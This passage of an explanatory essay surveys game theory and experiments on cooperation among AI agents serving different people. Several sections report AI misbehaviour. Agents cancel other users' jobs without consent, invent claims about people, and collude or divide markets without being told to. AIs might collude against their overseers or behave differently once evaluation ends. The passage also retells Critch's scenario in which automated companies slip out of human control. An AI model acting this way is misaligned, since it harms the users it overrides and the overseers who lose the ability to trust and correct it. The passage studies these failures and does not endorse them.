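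The response to the six-week delay is a weaker test, because rivals can't be sure that the delay is genuine. If METR confirmed the delay and OpenAI or Google then postponed a training run, that would be good evidence for an assurance game. If rivals used the time to get ahead, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, though it could also mean that they consider the danger smaller than Amodei does. The companies may not all be playing the same game. As with Alder and Birch, one developer that thinks the risk is low can be enough to keep the others racing.

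## If every person has a loyal AI, does the group do well?

Even if developers get through the race safely and everyone receives an AI that faithfully pursues its owner's goals, the group can still do badly. Ann's and Ben's assistants were loyal in this sense when they hoarded appointments at the clinic, and both owners ended up worse off. That was an invented game with two players, so it shows only that this can happen. Researchers have worked out more generally what else a group needs, and have watched AI agents share budgets, calendars and bookings on behalf of different people.

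### Delegation games

In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand their decisions to their own AI agent, and only the agents act. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control failures, where an agent serves its own principal badly, from cooperation failures, where the agents work badly together.

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a scenic beach road, and they slow each other down if they choose the same one. These are the payoffs, with the first car or passenger listed first.

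| First car, second car | What the cars get | What the passengers get |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car achieves its own goals better on the motorway, whatever the other car does, so both take it and the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. But the first passenger prefers the beach road. If the first car had the same preference, it would take the beach road and the passengers would get 4 and 6, the best possible result for each of them. Loyal cars are enough here because the passengers happen to want different roads.

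If the passengers have the same payoffs as the cars, and both cars are perfectly loyal, both cars still take the motorway and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the motorway, each passenger would average 4.

Sourbut and colleagues split control and cooperation into alignment (what the players want) and capability (how well they get it), which makes four measures. *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Since doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change their preferences, the measure first puts both sets of utilities on a common scale. If $\hat u_i$ and $u_i$ are the rescaled utilities of principal $i$ and their agent, then

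$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat u_i - u_i \rVert,$$

which is 1 if they have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. With ordinary straight-line distance, the first car in the table scores 0.24 and the second 0.90.

*Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to its best reply to the others. If the other car is on the motorway, a car can get either 3 or 2. A car that chooses by tossing a coin gets 2.5 on average, which is halfway between the two, so its individual capability is 0.5.

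*Collective alignment* measures how similar the players' preferences are to one another. It compares each player with an imaginary one who cares about the whole group:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\lVert \mu - u_i \rVert.$$

Here $m_i$ is the strength of player $i$'s preferences before rescaling, and $\mu$ is everyone's combined utility divided by their combined strength. The two cars score 0.35.

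*Collective capability* is how much the agents improve on selfish play. If the agents make no mistakes of their own, their score is the fraction they close of the gap between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best achievable average payoff. Cars that always crowd the motorway get an average payoff of 3 and score 0, while cars that take turns average 4 and score 1.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall short of the best they could have had. If $L$ is that shortfall and there are $n$ principals,

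$$L \leq \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) + r\left[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\right]+R.$$

The first term comes from differences between the agents' goals and their principals', where $\hat m_i$ is how strongly principal $i$ cares and $K$ is a constant. In the brackets, $w_\star$ is the best average the agents could achieve, $w_0$ is their worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and $w_\epsilon$ is the worst given the mistakes they do make. So $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is the possible loss from individual errors, and the rest is the loss from failing to cooperate. The factor $r$ converts the agents' units into the principals'.

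In a separate bound, the gap between the best achievable average and the average if everyone got their own favourite outcome is at most proportional to $1-\mathrm{CA}$, where CA is collective alignment. If two people each want the same road to themselves, even flawless agents can't give it to both at once.

The remainder $R$ is about fairness. Loyal, capable agents that cooperate perfectly will reach a Pareto-optimal outcome for their principals, but it may not maximize total welfare. For instance, the agents might weigh one passenger's comfort ten times as heavily as the other's. Loyalty doesn't solve this problem of choosing weights, which also arises in Harsanyi's theorem.

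Perfectly loyal AIs can also leave their principals with almost nothing. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each principal 99, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 100 while the other gets 0. Loyal and rational agents both defect, so each principal loses 98% of the range of possible payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues proved that this loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

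Loyal AIs can leave the group worse off even when their principals want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both principals receive the lower number in pounds. If the numbers differ, the principal whose agent went lower gets £2 more and the other gets £2 less. If both agents name 100, each principal gets £100. But an agent that names 99 against 100 earns its principal £101, which gives the other agent a reason to name 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, which leaves each principal with £2.

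The theorem is more useful for classifying failures than for predicting them. It measures collective capability by results, so we can't use it to predict whether two agents will manage to take turns. In simulations, principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, but these were random games with about ten outcomes, and coordination is easy in games that small.

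### Sending a tougher agent than yourself

So far, each principal has wanted the most loyal agent available. But a principal may do better with one whose goals differ from their own, if that changes how rivals behave. Economists call this *strategic delegation*, and John Vickers analysed it for companies in 1985.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each use an AI to decide how much computing time to sell. They have no costs, and the price per unit in pounds is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. If both AIs maximise profit, each sells 40 units. Now Alder tells its AI to count every unit sold as worth an extra £30. Alder's AI sells 60 units, and Birch's AI, which still maximises only profit, cuts back to 30 to stop the price falling too far. Birch can do the same, and if each company chooses its best bonus given the other's, both choose £24 per unit.

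| | Alder's profit | Birch's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AIs maximise profit | £1,600 | £1,600 | £40 |
| Only Alder's AI gets a sales bonus | £1,800 | £900 | £30 |
| Both AIs get a sales bonus | £1,152 | £1,152 | £24 |

Each company has deliberately given its AI a goal that differs from the company's own, and both companies are worse off, though their customers have gained because the price fell. In a negotiation, this may benefit nobody. If both sides send agents that refuse anything less than 60% of the money, no split satisfies both and the talks fail.

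Alder's trick works only if Birch's AI knows about the bonus and expects it to last. Otherwise Birch would go on selling 40 units, and Alder's best choice would be to sell 40 too. AI agents might make the trick easier, because a company could let its rivals inspect its agent's instructions, but they might also make it harder, because the company can change those instructions in seconds.

### One coordinator or an agent each?

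These games assume that agents work out the best move and make it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how AI agents actually behave when they serve different people. They used five models in 77 scenarios across four environments in which users share something scarce. In each, they compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team in which every user had their own agent. Agents could message each other in only some of the teams.

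In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In an example with four researchers, Nadia has 40 tests that executives will review on Monday, Viktor needs ten experiments for a paper, Omar wants some routine checks, and Rosa has a large build that she says could wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces) but have only 100 million. The jobs start automatically, so unless someone cancels some of them, they will use up the budget on work that never finishes.

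The researchers scored each night by the value of the completed jobs, as a percentage of the best possible plan.

| Shared computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Team without messages | 7% | 2% |

Each model achieved less than half as much when the work was split among loyal agents as when a single coordinator did it. But the coordinators also fell far short of the best possible result. Sonnet 5 lost 68% of the possible value even with no other agent to disagree with.

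As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, a smaller share of their members ever took any action. In Sonnet 5's teams the share fell from 66% to 10%, and in GPT-5.6-sol's it fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of bigger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs.

Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average, depending on the model. Sonnet 5's agents did this 0.59 times a night and Opus 5's never did. Nights with such interference usually ended with a higher score than other nights in the same scenario, presumably because somebody had at least freed up the budget. A user whose job vanished would hardly call that cooperation. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers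 did not check its judgments against people's.)

A smaller environment gave a similar result. Four users each wanted a software fix merged before a release deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test all four. Teams achieved 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the best plan's value, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. The coordinators almost always merged the more valuable fixes first, which the teams rarely did.

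### Failing your own patient

In the clinic environment, between 17 and 52 agents each act for one caller. The calendar is full, so an agent with an urgent patient has to move somebody's routine appointment and find that person another time. The researchers counted a success only if the urgent patient got a slot by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. Each patient's facts arrived in one call in half of the scenarios and over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative, in the rest.

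| Success rate | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts scattered | Coordinator, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

For three of the models, the teams nearly kept up when the facts about a patient came together, but fell well behind when the facts were scattered. Missing information explains only part of this. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning. Often the agent had booked the patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a waiting list, self-care advice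 or the emergency department. Messaging didn't reliably help. Opus 5's teams did better without it (81.0% against 69.5%), though they could still share notes about patients.

Unlike Ann's and Ben's assistants, which fought over slots, these agents were too reluctant to take one, and the person they failed was usually their own patient. In the terms of a delegation game, this looks like a failure of control rather than a conflict between loyal agents.

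In the remaining environment, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the researchers checked whether the final order or booking respected it. Coordinators succeeded about twice as often as teams. The request nearly always reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's context (the text the model was working from) before the agent paid in only 47–67% of cases. Depending on the model, 65–77% of team runs also included an edit that went against the request. More than half of the Claude teams' runs contained an invented claim about somebody.

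### How the teams caught up

Paliskara and colleagues fixed much of this with simple measures. For the computing budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the leads raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the coordinator's, but not those of teams of sixteen.

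In the clinic, the best instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. They raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%. For software fixes, telling everyone the priority order and having a lead drop the last fix brought both models to 97%. In the group bookings, a lead made no difference, but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages helped. With the block, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

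These results don't show that a well-organised team beats a coordinator, because their instructions differed. The leads were told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." The clinic's coordinators also didn't get the teams' improved instructions, and might have improved as much with them.

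The experiments also provide little evidence about rational conflict between people. The requests competed, but the researchers chose situations with room for sensible compromises. When the researchers added a team lead, the users told their agents to accept the lead's decisions, so they had in effect already agreed on an arbitrator. The users were also honest, and Rosa, for example, volunteered that her build could wait. If she had learned that the coordinator ranks jobs by urgency, she might have described it as urgent, and the coordinator would have had the same problem as the shared AIs considered earlier, whose users had an incentive to exaggerate.

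A plan that is best for the group can also be bad for some of its members. The leads' instructions described giving a user nothing as "a normal, defensible outcome". A user who expects to get nothing has a good reason to want their own agent, preferably one that doesn't give in easily. A harder test would tell each agent to finish its user's jobs whatever the lead decided.

Teams of agents can also fail when they all share a goal. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier research, mostly on such teams, that found many ways they break down. In one study they cite, simulated consulting and software firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned. Paliskara and colleagues' own results with the computing budget are consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities. Some of that inaction would probably have occurred even if all the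 agents had served one person.

### Crowded servers and empty fisheries

Agents can waste a shared resource even when self-interest would have led them to use it well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two servers. Server A broke down and later recovered, but its delayed status report still showed it as unavailable. In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round, when A could process six and B two. The agents had just received proof that A was working again.

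When the instructions explained that A could recover, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A every time, so six jobs finished and B went unused. Each agent had a 6/9 chance of success on A and would have been certain to succeed by switching to B, so this wasn't a prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, seven agents choose A and two choose B, which finishes eight jobs. The agents failed because they all had the same information and reasoned from it in the same way.

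All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after the good news. With two of them, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, more jobs finished when each agent in a group received a different number, even without instructions on how to use it. People who all rely on copies of one popular assistant could easily run into this problem, and making each copy more loyal wouldn't help.

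Agents that share a fishery have conflicting interests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier benchmark. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends that game. Five agents decide how much to catch, then write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, as did starting with a stocked treasury. Some of the rejected rules would have removed members, so an agent could have had a selfish reason to vote against them.

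One agent's restraint may achieve little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents that hold back soon lose out to those that don't, and concludes that the shared system has to enforce the limits. But cooperation between agents can harm other people. *Draining the Energy Commons* also cites experiments in which language-model agents colluded or divided up markets without being told to, which would benefit their owners at customers' expense.

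### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes how a whole economy of loyal AIs might go wrong. In his story, software that helps managers run companies works so well that managers let it do their jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and in time they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

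People get plenty of cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone has been harmed. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content. By the time everyone realises the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until humans can't survive.

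Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way, because whoever produces faster has a competitive advantage. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If he is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would change little, since another company would take its place.

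The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders lose in Critch's scenario. An AI loyal to them could compete just as hard, then hand over the proceeds or spend them on keeping its owners alive. If food and oxygen were running out, it would tell the board and look for a way to stop. The companies in the scenario have goals hidden in networks that nobody fully understands, and to Christiano this sounded like an ordinary failure to align each AI with its owner.

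Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop checking in, even after the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy for now while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. On that view, better alignment methods would help directly, because boards would give up less by keeping their AIs loyal.

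They also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano imagined most owners reinvesting 99% of their income while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third.) The owner would still be thousands of times richer than before. Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but thought that ruthless companies could gain a decisive advantage early on, through many small steps that never alarm anyone enough to prompt an agreement.

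One reviewer admired Critch's essay but doubted its assumption that the economy always adopts the most efficient option. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can rebel.

Christiano's question has an answer that doesn't require any AI to be disloyal. Suppose 100 people each own a company, and each company can earn its owner 10 by polluting, which does 1 worth of damage to each of the 100 owners. A loyal AI pollutes, because its owner gains a net 9. When all the companies pollute, each owner earns 10 but suffers 100 worth of damage, ending up 90 worse off than if none had polluted. This happens even though every AI did what was best for its own owner, given what the others were doing.

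Loyal AIs would presumably also warn their owners about this, and the owners would have good reason to want a law against pollution. Another participant in the debate argued that a few governments have enough power to impose such limits, and that leaders with honest AI advisers would act before a catastrophe that would kill them too. A critic of this view described two countries whose AIs are loyal but bad at bargaining. Each AI sincerely advises its leaders to commit to automatic retaliation, the leaders trust it because it does well at other tasks, and a war starts too fast for anyone to intervene. The reply was that leaders are unlikely to hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to AIs that can't foresee the danger.

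Christiano seems right that Critch's story, as written, contains misaligned AIs. The pollution example has none, but it ends badly only if the owners fail to make or enforce a rule they all want. Christiano also agreed that an aligned AI doesn't automatically succeed at bargaining.

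## Can AI make cooperation among people easier?

AI has some advantages over a human go-between. It can read a thousand people's opinions in minutes. Its owner can let the other side inspect its code, while nobody can inspect a human go-between's mind. It can also carry out an agreement even if its owner later regrets making it. If these abilities work as hoped, groups could find terms that suit everyone involved and trust each other to keep to them.

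### An AI mediator

Some mediators meet each side in private, then propose terms that everyone might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would agree. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five.

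Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The machine uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. Participants then rank those statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine writes a revised set for them to rank.

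To compare the machine with people, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups as mediator, trained them, and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateur mediators. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

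People's views also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, agreement did not change. But views also converged in rounds where a human mediator beat the machine, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general. AI could make such mediation much faster, since the machine writes a statement in seconds.

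The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised in response to criticism. Even so, the majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in only 20–26%.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, the meetings included no expert testimony or fact-finding.

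### Agreeing on a text

People can agree on a statement without agreeing on a decision. Dan, Eva and Finn could all endorse "feedback should be honest but considerate" and still want their shared assistant's bluntness set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Their measure of unanimity also requires only that everyone is on the same side of a question, so somewhat agreeing counts the same as strongly agreeing.

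The statements were not binding, so participants had little reason to lie. They would have more reason if the winning statement determined how an AI behaved. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to ranked elections like the machine's, so a participant could sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. They could also write an extreme opinion to pull the drafts toward their view. Tessler and colleagues say the method needs participants to contribute in good faith.

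Critics have objected to the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants never interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic debate. A later paper on the machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), presents it as one part of a larger process, with the rest done by human moderators or other AI systems.

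AI mediation is also limited by people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator reduces the work of mediating, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would let far more people take part, but a representative that misunderstands someone could agree to something they would have rejected.

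Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to AI mediators, because it covers every bargaining procedure. But an AI might be able to make the theorem's assumptions false. The delivery firms and the residents' association could let an AI examine their private records and report only whether a deal is possible and at what price. Neither side could then bluff about anything the records show. The firms' accounts might show what night deliveries are worth to them, but residents could still exaggerate how much they mind the noise, because no record shows that.

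### Programs that read each other

A mediator can propose a deal, but the parties still have to keep it. In 2004 Tennenholtz showed how software could make them keep it in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. At Ann and Ben's clinic, Ann and Ben each get 3 if both their assistants book one slot and 1 if both hoard slots. If only one assistant hoards, its owner gets 4 and the other owner gets 0. Suppose each assistant is a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Ann submits a program that books one slot if the other program is identical to it and hoards otherwise.

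If Ben submits the same program, the two match, each books one slot, and each owner gets 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program hoards and he gets at most 1. So neither owner can gain by switching programs. This is a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Ann also takes no risk by submitting her program, because it hoards against a program that always hoards. But it is also an equilibrium if both owners submit programs that always hoard, because neither can gain by switching alone.

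People already make conditional promises of this kind. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each party promises to perform if the other does. Such promises can help the parties cooperate but harm everyone else. For example, a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices can let every seller charge what a monopolist would.

Requiring an exact match makes cooperation fragile. If Ben's programmer adds a blank line, both programs hoard, even though the line doesn't change how his program works.

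A more tolerant program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because anything it proves is true. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

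The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, the theorem is that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. Here, S is "both programs cooperate". If S had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. So by Löb's theorem, S has such a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

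The same reasoning can also make programs defect. If two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, a proof of "both programs defect" would make that statement true, so they both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when one of these more trusting programs meets the more cautious kind, the trusting one cooperates and the cautious one defects.

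*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs do not simulate each other forever, because the chain has a 5% chance of stopping at each step and is 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. If Ben submits a program that always hoards, he gets 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15, well below the 3 he could have had.

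*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this approach works even when the other program is hard to interpret. This matters for neural networks, because nobody can prove much about what a large one will do. But with three players, the simple version can require a rapidly growing number of simulations, since each program may have to simulate two others. If each program has a 5% chance of acting without simulating, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be about 600 ten levels down.

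Ann's assistant would also need a full copy of Ben's, including its private instructions, which Ben may not want to share. Even if he shares them, he could then run a different version. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, only the Nash equilibria of the original game can be stable (leaving aside random choices of program). For Ann and Ben, the only stable outcome would then be that both hoard.

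Ann could test Ben's assistant instead of reading its code, but testing deters cheating only if the assistant can't distinguish a test from real use. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs generally cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. The researchers treat this partly as a warning, because AIs that understand each other well could also collude against the people who oversee them.

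### Racing to commit first

Programs that read each other can also enforce lopsided deals. Almost any outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as each party gets more than it could guarantee for itself. Ann could submit a program that hoards half the time if Ben's program always shows restraint, and hoards all the time if it doesn't. Ben does better to give in, averaging 1.5 to Ann's 3.5, because he gets only 1 if he refuses.

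Ben could do the same to Ann if he moved first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger that each side will rush to commit to a hard demand before the other does. If Ann and Ben both commit, neither program gives way and both hoard. Alder and Birch took a similar risk when one committed to suing and the other to refusing a low offer. AI could make such commitments harder to reverse, and could enter into them before anyone has thought them through.

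Being able to predict each other may not help AIs cooperate. If Ben's AI foresees that Ann's will insist on a demand, its best response is to give in. Ben's AI might therefore do better to make its own demand without first predicting what Ann's will do, and Ann's AI has the same reason not to predict what Ben's will do.

Very capable AIs might see this danger and find a way out. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued this for artificial superintelligence, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. But people or less capable AIs could make bad commitments first and leave later systems stuck with them.

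Ann's program could also commit to being fair, by cooperating fully with any program that accepts a fair split and less with one that demands more. Ben would then do best by being fair too. But they would still have to agree on what is fair. Different bargaining rules suited Ann and Ben when they shared the cupboard, and two programs committed to different rules of fairness can clash.

### What AI agents do when cooperation pays

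*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma and the traveller's dilemma. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

In one arrangement, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In another, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. In a third, players could let a mediator decide for them, following rules announced in advance. In the fourth, players could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on how they acted. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

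At the clinic, a good mediator would book one slot for each owner if both handed over the decision. If only one did, it would hoard for that owner. A good contract would require an assistant that hoards to give the other owner 2 points. If the other assistant booked one slot, hoarding would then bring 4 − 2 = 2 points, less than the 3 from booking one slot. If the other assistant hoarded, booking one slot would bring 2 points, more than the 1 from hoarding too. Each assistant would therefore do better to book one slot, whatever the other did.

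In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record only) | 0.32 | not calculated |
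| Reputation (also the records of past partners) | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. Earlier studies had blamed defection on training models to reason step by step, but Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without such reasoning defected too. Relying on models to have good intentions is therefore a poor way to get cooperation, and the arrangement makes a big difference.

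In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the differences in their results come from how the models played. Reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer who had no record. Extra information about past partners made results slightly worse. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also regularly missed the better equilibrium in an assurance game.

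Once an arrangement was in place, competitive pressure helped cooperation spread. The models that cooperated with other cooperators earned the most, and users switched to them. This is most encouraging for repeated play, where nobody has to enforce the arrangement.

However, the experimenters gave the players much that real parties lack. The mediator always did what it had announced, and the contract's payments happened automatically. Every player knew everyone's payoffs. Points were also worth the same to whoever received them, whereas a payment may not satisfy someone who misses an urgent medical appointment.

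### Competition among misaligned AIs

Having many AIs might help a person even if none of them serves that person faithfully. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI gives weight to patients' health but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are three drugs, and each AI overvalues only its own company's drug, by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the three AIs' preferences overvalues every drug by 0.1, so it ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

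In general, let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be the utility of AI $i$. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes within $\varepsilon$ of the user's, apart from a constant. In any Nash equilibrium among the AI providers, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would have given them, minus $2\varepsilon$.

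The proof is simplest if the user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the best one. If the user were doing much worse than with an aligned AI, any provider could get the user to switch by offering one. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this, so each must like the current result at least as much as the result an aligned AI would give. The current result must therefore score at least as well on any weighted mix of the providers' goals. One such mix is nearly the same as the user's own goals, so the user can't be doing much worse than with an aligned AI.

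This works only if the providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge acquits everyone reported as innocent and averages 5/3 instead of 2. If the prosecutor took the defence's strategy into account, they would gain by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence was hiding.

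There is some evidence that suitable mixes of AIs exist. The researchers created 100 AIs by rewording one prompt and had them rate films. The best weighted mix predicted people's average ratings with about 71% less error than the best single AI. A simple average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, so the weights matter. On American opinion surveys, a mix of language models also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did. In small simulated markets, users always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better.

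A bias that all the providers share will not cancel out. Suppose every AI overvalues all three drugs by 0.3 compared with no treatment, because the whole industry profits from prescriptions. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is then 0.15, and the doctor could lose as much as 0.3 under the guarantee. AI providers might share such a bias if they all earned more when people spent longer talking to their models.

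The result also assumes that the user knows how each AI will behave and makes the best use of it. An AI that behaves well during evaluation and differently afterwards would break the guarantee. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised, and it covers only one user or a group with identical goals. Competition might give Ann and Ben each a more faithful assistant, but the assistants would still have a reason to hoard appointments.

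### Who can trust the go-between?

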